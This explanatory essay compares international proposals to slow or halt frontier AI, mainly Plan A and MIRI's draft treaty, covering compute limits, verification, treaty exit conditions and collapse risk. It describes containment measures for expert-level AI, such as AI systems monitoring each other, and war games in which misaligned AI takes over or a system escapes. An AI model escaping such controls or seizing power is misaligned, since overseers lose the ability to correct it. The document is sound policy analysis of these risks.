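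4. Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing capacity that the other has added since signing.

| Period in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The United States adopts modest measures such as chip tracking and whistleblower protection |
| 2029 | It makes a deal with China; new training stops for about six months while engineers convert existing data centres to inference only and start building monitored ones |
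| Early 2030s | Training speeds up again under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | They stop raising the ceiling once AI reaches the level of the best human experts |
| Around 2040 | They go on to superintelligence, if researchers have learned how to make it safe |

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the monitored data centres "whitesites". In his description, the two governments would move the chips they had found into these licensed sites, which the other side's auditors could inspect, and chip factories would deliver only to licensed customers.

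The plan pauses at expert level because Alexander and the group think people could still contain AI of that ability. The sites' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Guards would search visitors for storage devices, and AI systems from rival companies would watch each other. Meanwhile, millions or even billions of these systems would work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. If they failed to solve it, the pause could continue indefinitely.

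Life during this slowdown would still change very fast. In the story, the economy is growing about 85% a year by 2033, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The government pays everyone, employed or not, a dividend from AI's profits.

The group estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does, but he supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

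His group has also run about 100 war games, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. This is weak evidence, because the group designed the games and ran few of this kind. The failures may be more informative. In about two games, governments limited compute without opening up the research, so scientists made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limit, and misaligned AI took over.

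### Plans A to D

AI safety researchers use the letters A to D for strategies that suit different levels of political will. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, set out the scheme in 2025.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which protects its companies' lead over foreign rivals | One to three years |
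| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead on safety | Several months |
| D | A small group of employees inside a company that keeps racing | Very little |

SAFA might move the leading developers from Plan D towards Plan C. The AI Futures Project also discusses a Plan S, which would shut down AI development. Kokotajlo doubts a shutdown would last and fears a secret project could eventually overtake countries that had stopped completely. He says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced governments could keep a deal for decades.

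### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is close to Plan S and includes the full draft text of a treaty. A council initially made up of only the United States and China would govern the treaty, and other countries would join in response to a mix of rewards and pressure.

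The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold for a "frontier" model in California's law. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek used for R1, released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

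Any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an unmonitored group of 16 running at half capacity would need about four years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues would also, reluctantly, restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because they think a limit on compute would fail otherwise. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year, then after a little over four years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would have needed 10²⁶ when the treaty began. A single discovery can also bring years of such progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor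 of about seven.

If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its AI project. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up America's lead, delay useful AI and risk leaking secrets. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%.

### Where the two disagree

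| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Slow progress, with pauses | Halt |
| AI research | Published for everyone to see | Largely forbidden if it advances general AI |
| Compute | Keeps growing, in data centres a rival can disable | Monitored; large training runs banned |
| Regulation | Each country regulates its own companies | A council led by the United States and China |
| Help from AI | Expert-level AI does most of the alignment research | Too risky to rely on |
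| Likely length | About a decade | As long as necessary, possibly decades |

Most of these differences come from disagreement over whether expert-level AI could be trusted to help with alignment. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, but that a billion honest AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might solve it in a few years. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and that stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

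The MIRI draft keeps more options open, because governments that had halted could later decide to develop expert-level AI under Plan A's rules. Returning to a halt is harder once such AI exists, since anyone who steals the weights can run it without training anything. But a halt leaves more time for the treaty to collapse before anyone has solved alignment.

### What must exist on the day of signing

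Kokotajlo says the two countries could start Plan A today if they switched their data centres off and let inspectors confirm it. But he estimates that getting the new monitoring working would take 6 to 18 months, even in a crash programme, and the chips would serve no customers in the meantime. Building the equipment beforehand would avoid most of that loss.

| Needed at signing | By which proposal | What could supply it |
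|---|---|---|
| The number and location of chips | Both | A chip registry and location checks |
| Evidence that existing data centres do no forbidden training | Both | Trials of monitoring equipment, with inspectors as a fallback |
| Legal power and expert staff to stop a company | Both | Federal legislation, and more specialists at CAISI |
| Protected ways to report a secret project | Both | Broader whistleblower laws |
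| A line for questions and accusations | Both | The US–China incident channel |
| A common measure of capability | Plan A | Joint tests by government institutes |
| A count of the operations in each training run | MIRI draft | Disclosure laws, which already use such thresholds |
| A definition of forbidden research | Mainly the MIRI draft | Nothing yet |
| Chips that a rival country can disable | Plan A, for new chips | Nothing yet |

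Both sides need good records of their chips. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could ruin a deal that both governments wanted, because China could not show inspectors chips it had lost track of, and American officials would probably suspect a secret project. He therefore favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

### A first deal limited to transparency

The two countries could agree to be more transparent with each other before they agreed to any limits. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building, and pursue a halt only as political support grew. Transparency is also the basic commitment under Plan A, and governments argue case by case about which projects are too dangerous. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the appeal: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

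Publishing everything is probably too ambitious for a first deal. Kokotajlo argued for it against co-authors who thought ordinary audits might be enough, and he suspects it is the least likely part of Plan A to happen. A smaller deal could require each country to declare its largest data centres, give notice of very large training runs and share summaries of safety tests. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a precedent. Under it, the United States and Russia still give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. It does not limit the number of launches, but it makes a test less likely to be mistaken for an attack.

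Such a deal should probably leave out AI in weapons, where *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules. It could also backfire if a country learned it was further behind than it had thought and decided to race harder. But it would cost little, and countries could check some of the declarations by satellite. Even if no treaty followed, each government would know more about what the other was doing.

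Auditing software might later reveal more without exposing trade secrets. In Kokotajlo's version, which nobody has built yet, Chinese auditors would bring their own AI to an American data centre on a sealed device. The AI would read everything, report only whether the company had broken a rule, and then be destroyed along with the device. American auditors would do the same in China.

### Verifying limits on research

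Research is much harder to monitor than large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out around half of those methods with the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half of what the MIRI draft would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

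Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms and sorts them by target.

| Target | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, spying, interviews, searches at short notice | Research needs few people and few chips |
| Known AI companies | Resident inspectors, AI that reviews all code | Proving that every piece of code was reviewed |
| Monitored chips | Checking training runs for unfamiliar methods | Shows nothing about other chips |
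| Spread of methods and models | Better security, limits on AI that can do AI research | Ideas are small and easy to leak |

Several of the proposals have precedents. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. But members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to inspect any site at short notice, so a right in a treaty may have little effect if governments are reluctant to use it.

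Inspectors would not have to find every secret laboratory, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Researchers eventually need big clusters to test their ideas, and most of those clusters would be monitored. If a company suddenly trained a model with an unfamiliar method, inspectors could ask where the method came from.

The threat of prison would also deter many people. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If it fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold saving in compute would take about 42 years instead of about four. A ban could therefore keep a limit on training useful for decades, even if some research continued.

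That estimate holds only if people do the research. If AI can do it before the treaty begins, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of the model. Starting early is therefore more valuable than having perfect inspections. *additional research for plan a*, a post from the AI Futures Project, warns that secret projects become much more worrying if a deal starts after AI has taken over most of the research.

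Scher does not say which research a treaty should ban, and that may be the hardest question. Training models on human ratings, for example, began partly as safety research but also helped make ChatGPT a successful product. A ban broad enough to stop companies from evading it by relabeling their projects would also stop much of the work that might make AI safe.

### When the limits should end

Scher and colleagues would lift the halt once alignment researchers had succeeded for years and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. These are sensible aims, but governments could argue for years about whether anyone had met them.

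Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for better wording in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None defines conditions for success that would end the treaty, and most specify only how a dissatisfied country can leave.

Finke grades possible conditions by how well they reflect the real danger, how easily countries can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before. The table covers the first two.

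| Condition for relaxing the limits | Reflects the danger | Easy to verify |
|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High |
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| A country cites extraordinary events and withdraws | Low | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded |

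Some conditions would be easy to manipulate. Anyone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident on purpose. A test of safeguards might also give false reassurance. Finke describes a system that no tester fully defeated in about 3,000 hours. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people fully defeated it within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on compute. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as someone outside the treaty catching up. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

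The weak point is the end of the fifth year, when a government that wanted to race would only have to reject every proposal and refuse an extension. Companies that expected this could spend the five years stockpiling chips. Keeping the limits in force until the parties agreed to relax them would be safer, although some governments might then refuse to sign.

### If the deal collapses

Plan A has a similar problem on a larger scale, because it lets compute grow for years. Kokotajlo gives the example of countries that are a year away from superintelligence when they sign in 2029. If the deal failed in 2033, their additional chips might get them there in a month. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this stockpile to fuel waiting for a spark. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

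Suppose the chance of catastrophe is r₀ without a deal, r₁ if a deal holds and r₂ if it collapses. A deal then reduces the danger only if its chance of collapse is below

(r₀ − r₁) / (r₂ − r₁)

Suppose the risk of losing control of AI is 10% if the race continues, 2% if a deal holds and 30% if a deal collapses. A deal is then worthwhile only if its chance of collapse is below 29%. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to escape control if the race continues. If that risk is 60%, and the risk after a collapse is 70%, a deal that would reduce the risk to 2% if it held is worthwhile even with an 85% chance of collapse. People who disagree about Plan A may therefore just disagree about how dangerous the race is now.

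The plan's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". New American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them a code, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, where a rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. For example, the American ones could be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

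Rodriguez doubted in the interview that this would deter cheating, because a country that disabled its rival's chips would soon lose its own, so it might tolerate a violation to save its economy. Kokotajlo wants the threat to be costly to carry out so that nobody uses it in a trade dispute, but he admits that a government might cheat anyway, betting that the others would not follow through. Friedman worries instead that vulnerable data centres would tempt a country to strike first or to destroy them after a false alarm.

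Another option is to stop building data centres but allow better training methods. If the deal failed, the countries would need time to build more chips before they could race at full speed. This option would also avoid the need for remote switches, which would be a prime target for hackers. Governments have no reason to install such switches before they agree on a treaty. Kokotajlo calls the option reasonable, but he notes that nobody can uninvent a training method and that safer AI may need extra compute.

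### Delayed benefits and concentrated power

A long halt could delay cures for diseases, and people would die as a result. This objection is stronger against the MIRI draft than against Plan A, which aims for expert-level AI within about ten years. But a halt would leave current models in use, and Kokotajlo thinks those alone would change society over the following 20 years as much as the internet did. Alexander, like Winter and Bullock, worries that a very long delay would leave the world without AI that might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

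Both proposals give governments new power over companies, and the MIRI draft would also monitor thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that, without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a good reason for some control over developers, but it does not show that every power in the draft is safe. Scher warns that governments could use such monitoring for political repression. Requiring court orders and sharing control of shutdowns could limit this danger, and the same safeguards would suit chip records and monitoring equipment.

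Plan A spreads power more widely but leaves more disputes unresolved. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a reply to the AI Futures Project, objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. If a Chinese regulator approved a project that frightened the United States, American officials could complain, impose tariffs or threaten to disable the chips. Kokotajlo expects formal procedures to develop with time. He also thinks the most likely failure is that regulators mistakenly approve something dangerous, especially in the first years, so it would be wise to agree on some procedures before training resumes.

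### Whether governments would agree

Friedman objects that the AI Futures Project treats worldwide participation as easy and treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could volunteer in return for money or a share of the data centres. A reader of the project's announcement raised the possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies before making any deal with China.

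China may also prefer to wait. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. Even so, he guesses that the United States, because it is ahead, is less likely than China to want a deal.

Governments sometimes change course quickly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they became allies in 1941. In many of the war games, players agreed to shut AI down, but usually only after a system had escaped, when it was too late.

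Since publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. China would be more likely to believe an American government that had already made some sacrifices, and the rules would start working even if the talks failed. American companies would still be ahead in compute. He also thinks that much of China's progress comes from copying American models, so slower American progress would slow China too.

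Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A partial slowdown would leave more time. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese ones at full speed, a six-month lead would last a year. If Chinese companies also slowed to three-quarters of their current speed because they had less to copy, the lead would last two years. The United States could give its rules an end date, extend them if China adopted similar ones, and open talks on the day its own rules took effect.
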